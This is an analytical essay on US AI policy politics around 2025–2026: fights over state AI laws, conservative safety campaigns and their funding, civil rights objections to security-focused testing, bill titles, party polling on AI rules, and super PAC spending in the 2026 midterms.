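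Justin reported for Bloomberg Government that the White House later tried to limit state AI laws through a defence bill, and that Sanders objected again, joined by the governors of Utah and Florida. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), one conservative policy expert complained that by October 2026 any such proposal risked being dismissed as "a gift to big tech" before anyone had discussed its details. Another panellist thought Congress might still agree to override state laws, but only those on safety testing. If he is right, Republicans are less attached to safety testing laws, which matter most for frontier models, than to state laws on children and consumers.

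### The Humans First letter

In May 2026 populists asked for federal testing too. More than 60 Trump allies signed a letter calling for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, Axios reported on 18 May in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. Humans First, a conservative group that Kremer chairs, organised the letter. Approval would go further than testing, because officials could withhold it. The request resembles the licensing that Altman once proposed.

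The signatories combined security arguments with populist ones. They warned that AI systems could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and wanted the government to treat these systems as seriously as it treats nuclear systems and aircraft. Safety advocates had been making these arguments for years. But in the letter, the signatories also attacked "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public", and defined "America First" as "American strength, American security, and the protection of our people first". They said America should lead the world in AI innovation, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

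Many of the signatories were pastors, but professional AI campaigners also signed. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years. These campaigners may therefore have shaped the security content more than the pastors did.

Bannon said the letter "takes us next level", but the order Trump signed in June provided only for voluntary testing. Axios had reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. According to Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" in October whose proposals included export controls and visa restrictions.

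### The charge that safety groups are a front

Some of Trump's allies reply that AI safety is a campaign for regulation run by wealthy liberals, who use conservative spokespeople to disguise it. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his claim to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She estimated that a few donors had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Most of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances.

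The donors and the groups they support are real, but Sacks's phrase "propaganda money" is misleading because some of the money paid for technical research, including at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks also argued that the money explains why people in China are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors had created the public's distrust, people would probably name the dangers the donors care about. Open Philanthropy said its work was nonpartisan and that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its concern about AI's risks.

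The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, published larger figures in April 2026. Its total of $5.9 billion over six years covers everything a group of donors has given, according to Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*. That includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds work such as global health. The donors also include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, whose political donations need not have anything to do with AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) introduced the total by saying that the movement had spent billions on shaping the debate about AI. Weiss-Blatt's estimate for AI risk is about a sixth of the total.

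The group's claim that 99.8% of the money went to Democrats is also shaky. In its summary, the percentage refers to more than $611 million in political donations from the whole group of donors. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti applies the same percentage only to Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Both could be true by coincidence, but one is probably a mistake. There is little doubt that the donors favored Democrats, since the summary lists $135 million in political donations from Moskovitz, all to Democrats.

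The most pointed accusation came from the Bull Moose Project, which said that the movement had retained half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections, and that the pattern was to "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship". Safety groups do pay for outreach to Republicans, sometimes openly. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the group $40 million.

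The AI industry also works with both parties. Leading the Future, its main network of political committees, has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. One of the two men who run the network co-founded a Republican consultancy, and the other used to work for the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer (Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*). Citing an article in Wired, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the industry, accused the network's non-profit arm of courting left-leaning influencers without disclosing who was paying. Nathan Leamer, who runs that non-profit, has accused Transformer of taking money from Open Philanthropy and similar organisations. Transformer publishes a list of its donors, but Leamer did not provide one for his own groups when asked.

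### Who founded Humans First

The accusation fits Humans First better than it fits most groups. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account, says that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First and did not mention their jobs on the group's website. The Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Washington Examiner also traces Humans First to a project of the Center.

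Humans First began as an alliance across party lines. Dozens of people met in a New York church hall in March 2026. Allen represented the populist right, and an organiser known for his work in an anti-Trump climate movement helped run the event. A month later Humans First became a conservative group under Kremer. She told the Examiner that the original idea could not work because left and right operate differently and "our lexicon is different". The Dossier saw the change as proof that the group was disguising itself, and wrote that nobody can change an authentic movement's ideology but "you can change the wrapper on a product".

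Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the Center before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. Her reply does not contradict the account of how the group began or rule out current support from other safety donors. The critics have shown where Humans First came from, but not that anyone tells Kremer what to say. A conservative deciding whether to join would still have wanted to know who set the group up.

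The Dossier also accepts that Bannon's opposition to AI might be genuine, and says that the organisers "harvested" such views instead of creating them. It objects more strongly to the word "safety", which it treats as a cover for censorship. One of its readers commented that gun owners "have learned to distrust" the word because they see it as a disguise for gun control. Some Republicans would have been wary of "AI safety" even if Biden had never used the term.

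### Security arguments and populist motives

The fight over state laws is the best evidence that populist motives mattered more than the security wording. Supporters of the ban made the argument about China, and they lost to Republicans who talked about children, states and technology companies. The governors accepted the goal of AI dominance but still opposed the ban. This happened months before Humans First was founded, so its donors can't have created the opposition, although groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation were already lobbying against the ban.

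The security arguments affected what populists asked for. A senator who worries about chatbots and teenagers might propose age checks or the right to sue, but has no obvious reason to want tests of whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons. The signatories of the Humans First letter had such a reason when they wrote to Trump the month after Anthropic announced Mythos, because hacking by AI had become a concrete worry. Most of them were probably willing to confront the AI companies because of their populism, but the security arguments help explain why they demanded tests of frontier models.

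Kremer and Bannon also went further than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both softened their requests for regulation by 2025. Their distrust of the companies gave them less reason to hold back.

This support could prove narrow, however, because the White House and its allies can concede child protection without accepting mandatory tests of frontier models. Independent Women praised Trump's framework for letting states enforce their laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection. A Republican who joined the fight over those issues could accept that offer and leave testing voluntary.

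## How Democrats and civil rights groups responded

Democrats in Congress mostly wanted the government to test AI models for national security risks, and their main complaint about Trump's June 2026 order on testing was that companies could ignore it. Civil rights groups had the more basic objection that a model can pass every test for hacking and weapons and still help a landlord turn away tenants because of their race, and that no security agency is responsible for checking for such discrimination.

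The disagreement began before Trump returned to office. Around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that existential threats from AI were "profound", but that other threats, such as faulty and discriminatory systems, were already harming people and could "also feel existential" to them. The AI Now Institute, which quotes the speech, argues that concern about extreme risks often got more attention than such harms in policy fights.

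### What "security" leaves out

The American institute was already paying less attention to discrimination while "safety" was still in its name. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) describes a workshop that NIST held in November 2023 to plan the institute's work. The proposed working groups included one on "Society and Technology". Oduro, who works for the research group Data & Society, suggested that every group consider bias, since it can affect model evaluations, red-teaming and synthetic content. NIST did not adopt this suggestion, and the Society and Technology group became the Safety & Security group.

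Oduro thinks governments now study the harms that threaten the state. In Britain, this focus allowed work on child sexual abuse images but not on bias. She summarises a decade of official language as a move "from ethical to trustworthy to responsible to safe to secure". If she is right, civil rights groups had lost much of what they wanted before any government renamed its AI safety institute.

Saubestre (2026), in *Trump’s AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*, uses housing to explain why AI may need rules of its own. A White House legislative proposal from March 2026 said that states should not burden the use of AI "for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". Software can screen thousands of rental applications using historical patterns that reflect decades of discrimination, while each rejected applicant sees only one refusal. The proposal would leave racial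 discrimination in housing illegal, but it could stop states from requiring the audits that would reveal such discrimination across applications.

State AI laws became the main point of dispute in December 2025, when Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge them in court. Eight civil rights organisations, including the NAACP, condemned the order in *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They complained that Trump had singled out laws on algorithmic discrimination. Damon Hewitt, who heads the Lawyers' Committee, said that leading the world in technology "means nothing" if Americans have to give up their civil rights for it. Melanie Campbell of the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation called the order a "veiled attempt to frame AI as a national security race". Shavon Arline-Bradley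 of the National Council of Negro Women warned that the order would weaken protections against false information, with severe consequences for healthcare.

The administration has since acted against one of these laws, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit challenging it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Surveillance is a harder problem for a security agenda, because security agencies may be the ones doing it, and an official who defines AI security as protection from attackers has no reason to count that as a danger. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that governments should not adopt powerful AI without clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).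 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose partly because the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the company's AI to surveil Americans.

Democrats also wanted companies held responsible for their products. At a January 2026 hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California pressed Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, on whether federal agencies were still paying for xAI's chatbot Grok after it had generated sexual images of people (Lima-Strong, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, 2026). When Trump and six technology executives signed their voluntary accord that September, Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026).

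The civil rights agenda also has gaps. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, contains seven essays on subjects such as hiring, disability, immigration enforcement and voting. None of their titles mentions weapons or AI that escapes human control. Groups that defend people against biased software have as much reason to specialise as groups that worry about pathogens, but a government that followed only one of these agendas would miss the dangers the other covers.

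### Testing by closed agencies

Critics also argue that treating AI as a security matter hands it to agencies the public can't monitor. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes how the June order does this. The order gives the NSA a classified benchmark to apply, but it doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Researchers and journalists therefore can't tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Hickok thinks even some of a model's developers may not learn the results if they lack security clearance.

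She accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to hide the test questions but a weak reason to hide everything else. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing the standard of evidence and the kinds of capability that bring a model under the order. In September 2026, neither the government nor the companies had to say which firms had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

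Secrecy also matters to civil rights groups because people who suspect that an AI system treated them unfairly usually need evidence about how it works, and classified tests can't provide it. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the order creates no enforceable rights for people harmed by AI.

Civil society groups made the same complaint to the Biden administration. In July 2024, they wrote to officials about a planned memorandum on AI and national security, saying that "despite pledges of transparency, little is known" about the AI the government was deploying (Brennan Center, 2024). The problem therefore comes partly, under either party, from putting security agencies in charge.

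Groups outside the Democratic Party also want more openness. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked Trump to publish the testing framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

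Members of Congress had already begun asking why the renamed US institute had stopped publishing reports on leading models. According to a letter about the institute published by Sen. Ted Budd's office (2026), making test findings "open and available benefits future researchers". Budd is a Republican, so the administration can't dismiss the demand as a Democratic attack.

Sen. Mark Warner, by contrast, welcomed the NSA's role. In his office's *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), he said his committee had voted to give the agency this work in each of the last three years' intelligence bills. Members of that committee can see classified material, so secrecy may trouble them less than it troubles a civil rights lawyer. But Warner feared the administration might use the testing partnerships to press companies into changing their products for partisan reasons. Secret testing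 would make that pressure harder for anyone else to notice.

### The defence of a narrower agenda

Supporters of the narrower agenda reply that a broader one could not have survived under Trump. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation was relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie attributed "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name" to support from both parties. FedScoop thought the institute's main role looked "more or less the same".

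Events a year later support this reply. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte to make the institute permanent and give it $20 million a year, twice its budget. An institute that also tested for racial bias would probably not have won every Republican vote. Obernolte thought the institute needed closer to $100 million. Lofgren said she would have backed that amount, and Kratsios agreed that the institute could use more money (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The institute had still not received the extra money by November.

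The reply explains why the institute stopped talking about fairness, but it doesn't justify secrecy, since a body with a narrow remit can still publish its results. It also doesn't explain who should look for discrimination instead. When Britain's institute stopped working on bias, ministers named other programmes that would deal with it, whereas the Trump administration went to court against a state that had tried to address it.

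Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, analysed 10,068 public comments that officials received on Trump's AI Action Plan. They found that about 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer rules. The 94% figure covers several concerns together, so it doesn't show how many respondents cared about discrimination in particular.

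Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a broader agenda in October 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set frontier-model standards that address loss of control, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Companies would have to disclose risks and report serious incidents. The framework also covers children and "consequential decisions", a term lawmakers often use for decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

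One of Cantwell's aides suggested a sensible way to limit secrecy. People with national security expertise could test whether a model helps design weapons, while outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. But Cantwell has not yet written the framework into a bill or settled the penalties, so the framework is only weak evidence that a broad agenda could pass.

### Security language from Democrats

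Democrats had used the language of security and competition while Biden was president. The AI Now Institute gives the example of the National AI Research Resource, a public investment proposal first presented as a counterweight to the power of large AI companies. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 recast it as a way to make the country more competitive. In August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress urged California's governor to reject SB 1047, the state's bill on frontier models, because of its possible effect on "the innovation economy of California".

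In 2026 Democrats more often used this language to ask for stricter rules. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, accepted the security case for the June order, calling the risks from models' hacking abilities "real" in his office's *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*. But he objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". He also criticised the lack of guidance on what would happen after a test found a threat, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

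Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee, went further in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He said that developers must share dangerous models with the government before release and that this "shouldn’t be optional". He also said "We can beat China". His statement covers cyber attacks and biological weapons but doesn't mention discrimination.

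Two months later, five Democratic senators, including Warner, complained that the administration's unpredictable limits on access to American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted Congress to write public rules. Here, American leadership was an argument for transparency, since companies can't plan around rules they haven't seen.

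In September Beyer led a letter from ten representatives of both parties, who wrote that recent AI incidents had "profound implications for economic and national security". They asked House leaders to take up bills on "AI oversight, security, and transparency" (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Security language had not stopped Democrats from demanding more of companies, but that language did little for civil rights groups, because the incidents were break-ins and escapes.

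### Bill titles and what the bills require

Lawmakers have used most of the competing terms in bill titles. California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, combined terms that appealed to nearly everyone, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has "transparency" in its title and became law. The table compares SB 53 with five other measures.

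| Title | Sponsor's party | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California) | Democrat | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York) | Democrat | Almost the same as California's |
| AI Transparency Act (Utah) | Republican | Developers publish their safety practices and child protection plans |
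| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Congress) | Republican, with a Democrat | Developers take part in federal testing before release |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (Congress) | Democrat, with a Republican | Government agencies track AI incidents and risks better |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Congress) | Independent and Democrat | Nobody may develop superintelligence |

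The words "safety" and "security" in a bill's title are poor guides to its strength. The German Marshall Fund describes the California and New York laws as almost identical, though only New York's has "safety" in its title. Warner's "Secure" bill put its main duty on the government instead of developers. Patriotic titles can be misleading too. Tech Policy Press says the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, whose title sounds like a promise of dominance, would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems.

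Words that describe an action are more informative. The "transparency" bills mostly require companies to publish information, the "evaluation" bill requires them to submit to tests, and the "ban" bill imposes a prohibition. Even these words don't indicate the penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, whereas fines under the Risk Evaluation Act would start at $1 million a day. Republican Senator Todd Young also proposed testing standards in a bill that Cantwell co-sponsored, but Roll Call reports that they would be voluntary.

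The sponsor's party is not a reliable guide either. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on frontier developers' transparency. Democrats introduced four, Republicans introduced four, and the two parties introduced one together. Illinois, which Democrats run, banned AI therapy through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, whose title doesn't mention AI.

None of the main duties in the table concerns discrimination. States and cities have mostly dealt with that in separate laws, such as Colorado's law and New York City's requirement that companies audit AI hiring tools for bias. Trump's December 2025 order exempted state laws on child safety but not those on discrimination.

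## What polls, message tests and the 2026 midterms show

Polls give little sign that the term "AI safety" puts voters off. Large majorities of Republicans support rules on AI even when pollsters call them safety rules. People who replaced the term assumed that it put their audience off, which may be true of some officials in Washington. Nobody knows whether talk of security or American leadership would win over many more voters, because researchers have published few tests of the wording.

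### Support for AI rules by party

In 2025 Gallup asked American adults to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", even if they slowed AI development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer such rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports on May interviews with 1,002 registered voters, who chose whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. In July, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gave national results and results for competitive states and districts. Its questions covered a new federal agency for AI and a government test for programs that make important decisions, such as whom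 to hire. In October, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

| Poll | What respondents favoured | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Putting the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% |
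| Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | A federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules | 85% | 79% |
| Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | A government test for AI that makes important decisions | 82% | 78% |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | More government regulation instead of self-regulation | 82% | 61% |

The gap between the parties is 4 to 9 points in the first four rows and 21 points in the last. The Georgia question set the government against companies, which may have reminded Republicans of their dislike of big government. But that poll also covered only one state and was taken a few weeks before an election. The word "regulate" probably doesn't explain the larger gap, since the question about a federal agency also mentioned enforcing regulation.

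Most Republicans (78%) supported testing AI programs to check, among other things, that they "do not have unintended biases". This is awkward for the Trump administration, which had turned against work on AI fairness. But the question also mentioned privacy and security, so the result doesn't show how many Republicans cared about bias in particular.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about working with other countries. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other governments, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Few voters in either party trusted AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety". The share was 18% among Republicans and 8% among Democrats in a late 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders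 to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

### The 71% and 79% figures

When Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, news reports quoted two figures to show how worried Americans were about AI. One came from a Quinnipiac University poll of registered voters. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that 71% preferred stricter guardrails. The headline of the original release, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (29 September 2026), says that 71% "Prefer Candidates Who Support Stricter AI Guardrails", so the figure is about candidates as well as rules.

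Quinnipiac's analyst, Tim Malloy, loosely described the question in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) as a choice between a candidate "into the guardrails and slow it down a bit" and one who was "more go, go, go". If the actual wording was similar, the question combined rules and speed, and someone who wanted strict rules without a slowdown had no obvious answer.

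Malloy said the 71% included voters from both parties, but WSHU gives a party breakdown only for data centres, which 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats would oppose in their community. The 71% is therefore weak evidence of how Republicans respond to talk of guardrails.

The second figure is harder to trace because Tom's Hardware didn't name a pollster when it wrote that 79% of Americans think AI safety is more important than having frontier models. It also wrote that 73% would resist a data centre in their neighbourhood, which Hindustan Times attributes to Quinnipiac, so the 79% may come from Quinnipiac too. The 79% figure is not worth relying on without the question or the sample.

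A better-documented result appeared the next day in a separate poll of adults, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

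### Safety compared with beating China

Americans care about competition with China, but they give it a lower priority than safety. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition with China, but most people in both parties wanted human control.

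The respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call both important. Other pollsters asked people to choose between the two. In Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), two-thirds of voters put safe use of AI ahead of competition with China, and 74% wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI.

An older poll combined leadership and safety in a single answer. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked voters to choose between two uses for America's lead in AI. TIME reported that 50% wanted to use it to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. This is only weak evidence that appealing to American leadership wins support for safety, because the institute did not report how many people would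 have backed the same restrictions without any mention of a lead.

Quinnipiac's poll of adults gives some support to talking about AI safety as security. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. An advocate who wants tests for both dangers might therefore begin with misuse. But eight in ten people want AI under human control, so the advocate has little reason to avoid discussing autonomous agents.

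### Message tests and a warning from climate research

None of these polls shows that wording changed anyone's opinion. Gallup and Fox News asked different people different questions a year apart, so a gap between their results could have many causes. An experiment would keep everything the same except the reason given. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 3,000 people into three groups and asks them all whether the government should test advanced AI models before release. She tells the first group that the tests would prevent accidents, the second that they would protect national security, and the third that they would keep America ahead of China. If Republicans in the second group supported testing much more than those in the first, the security argument would be the likely reason.

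Published experiments of this kind on AI are scarce. Campaigns may well run their own, but they have little reason to share the results with opponents.

Researchers have tested a similar change of wording on climate change. For *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), Myers, Nisbet and colleagues surveyed 1,127 Americans online in December 2010 and sorted them into six groups by their existing views, from alarmed to dismissive. Each person then read one of three news articles, assigned at random, that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. All three articles also described the benefits of acting.

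The health article was the most likely to make people feel hopeful, a response the researchers considered consistent with support for action. The national security article tended to anger people who were already doubtful or dismissive of climate change, so it may have backfired with them. It might have been expected to persuade these readers, since many American conservatives care about national security and doubt climate change.

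Myers and colleagues measured emotions, not votes or support for a particular law, and they were cautious about the adverse result. AI also differs from climate change because most Republican voters already want safeguards. The closest equivalent to the climate doubters is probably the officials and donors who think AI safety is a pretext for regulation. Leicht expected such people to see through a reworded proposal. The climate experiment suggests that they might also resent it, but somebody would have to test this on AI.

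Messages about health may also be worth testing. Advocates have mostly tried security and leadership, though the Republicans who defended state AI laws in 2025 talked about children.

### The super PACs

Both sides of the argument over AI rules spent heavily on the November 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First's advocacy arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

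*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a Democratic committee, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. The network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. Public First also backed Republicans through an affiliated committee, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Having separate committees lets a network give each party's voters a different message, though it doesn't prove that either network did.

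Scripps News found that money linked to Leading the Future had paid for television advertisements, text messages and mailings in 36 congressional races. Press coverage gives more detail about their cost than their wording, so the network's public statements are the next best guide. In May it praised Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and others for supporting a "pro-growth technology agenda", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). In September its strategist Zac Moffatt, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, spoke of "leading the world in AI" and of policies to "protect workers, families, and communities", without using the word "safety".

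Obernolte also sponsored the bill to make the federal testing institute permanent, so Leading the Future's support for a candidate did not mean the candidate opposed testing.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
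| Candidates elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

The winning candidates Public First backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier models, lost a Democratic congressional primary. The network spent $8 million against him.

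### Why the results say little about wording

Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money and messages about AI may not have decided the race. Voters were also choosing between Democrats in one part of Manhattan, so the result is not evidence of which arguments persuade Republicans.

The success rates mostly reflect which candidates each network picked. Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats, some with little record on AI, so its 85% success rate is unsurprising. The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of election records, as summarised by HR NEWS. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, where voters from both parties would have judged the message.

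In those elections, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the network that backed them. Democrats won decisively across the country. Republicans backed by American Mission lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina, while a Democrat backed by Think Big kept his seat in Florida. Several Republicans supported by Public First's affiliated committee also lost, and the group did better with Democrats. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points and committees linked to Leading the Future had spent more than $4 million on her. She might have lost regardless of what those committees said about AI.

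Many candidates also talked about data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio used voters' unease about them against Republican incumbents. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that in one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or a "major factor" in their decision. Voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of AI could both have given that answer. Days before the election, HR NEWS wrote that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

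Rutinel's victory is slightly more informative because he made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. It shows that a Democrat with a record of regulating AI can win in a good year for Democrats. A super PAC could test whether "security" wins more votes than "safety" by sending two versions of the same leaflet to randomly chosen households in one district and surveying them afterwards. This would cost far less than the $8 million spent against Bores.
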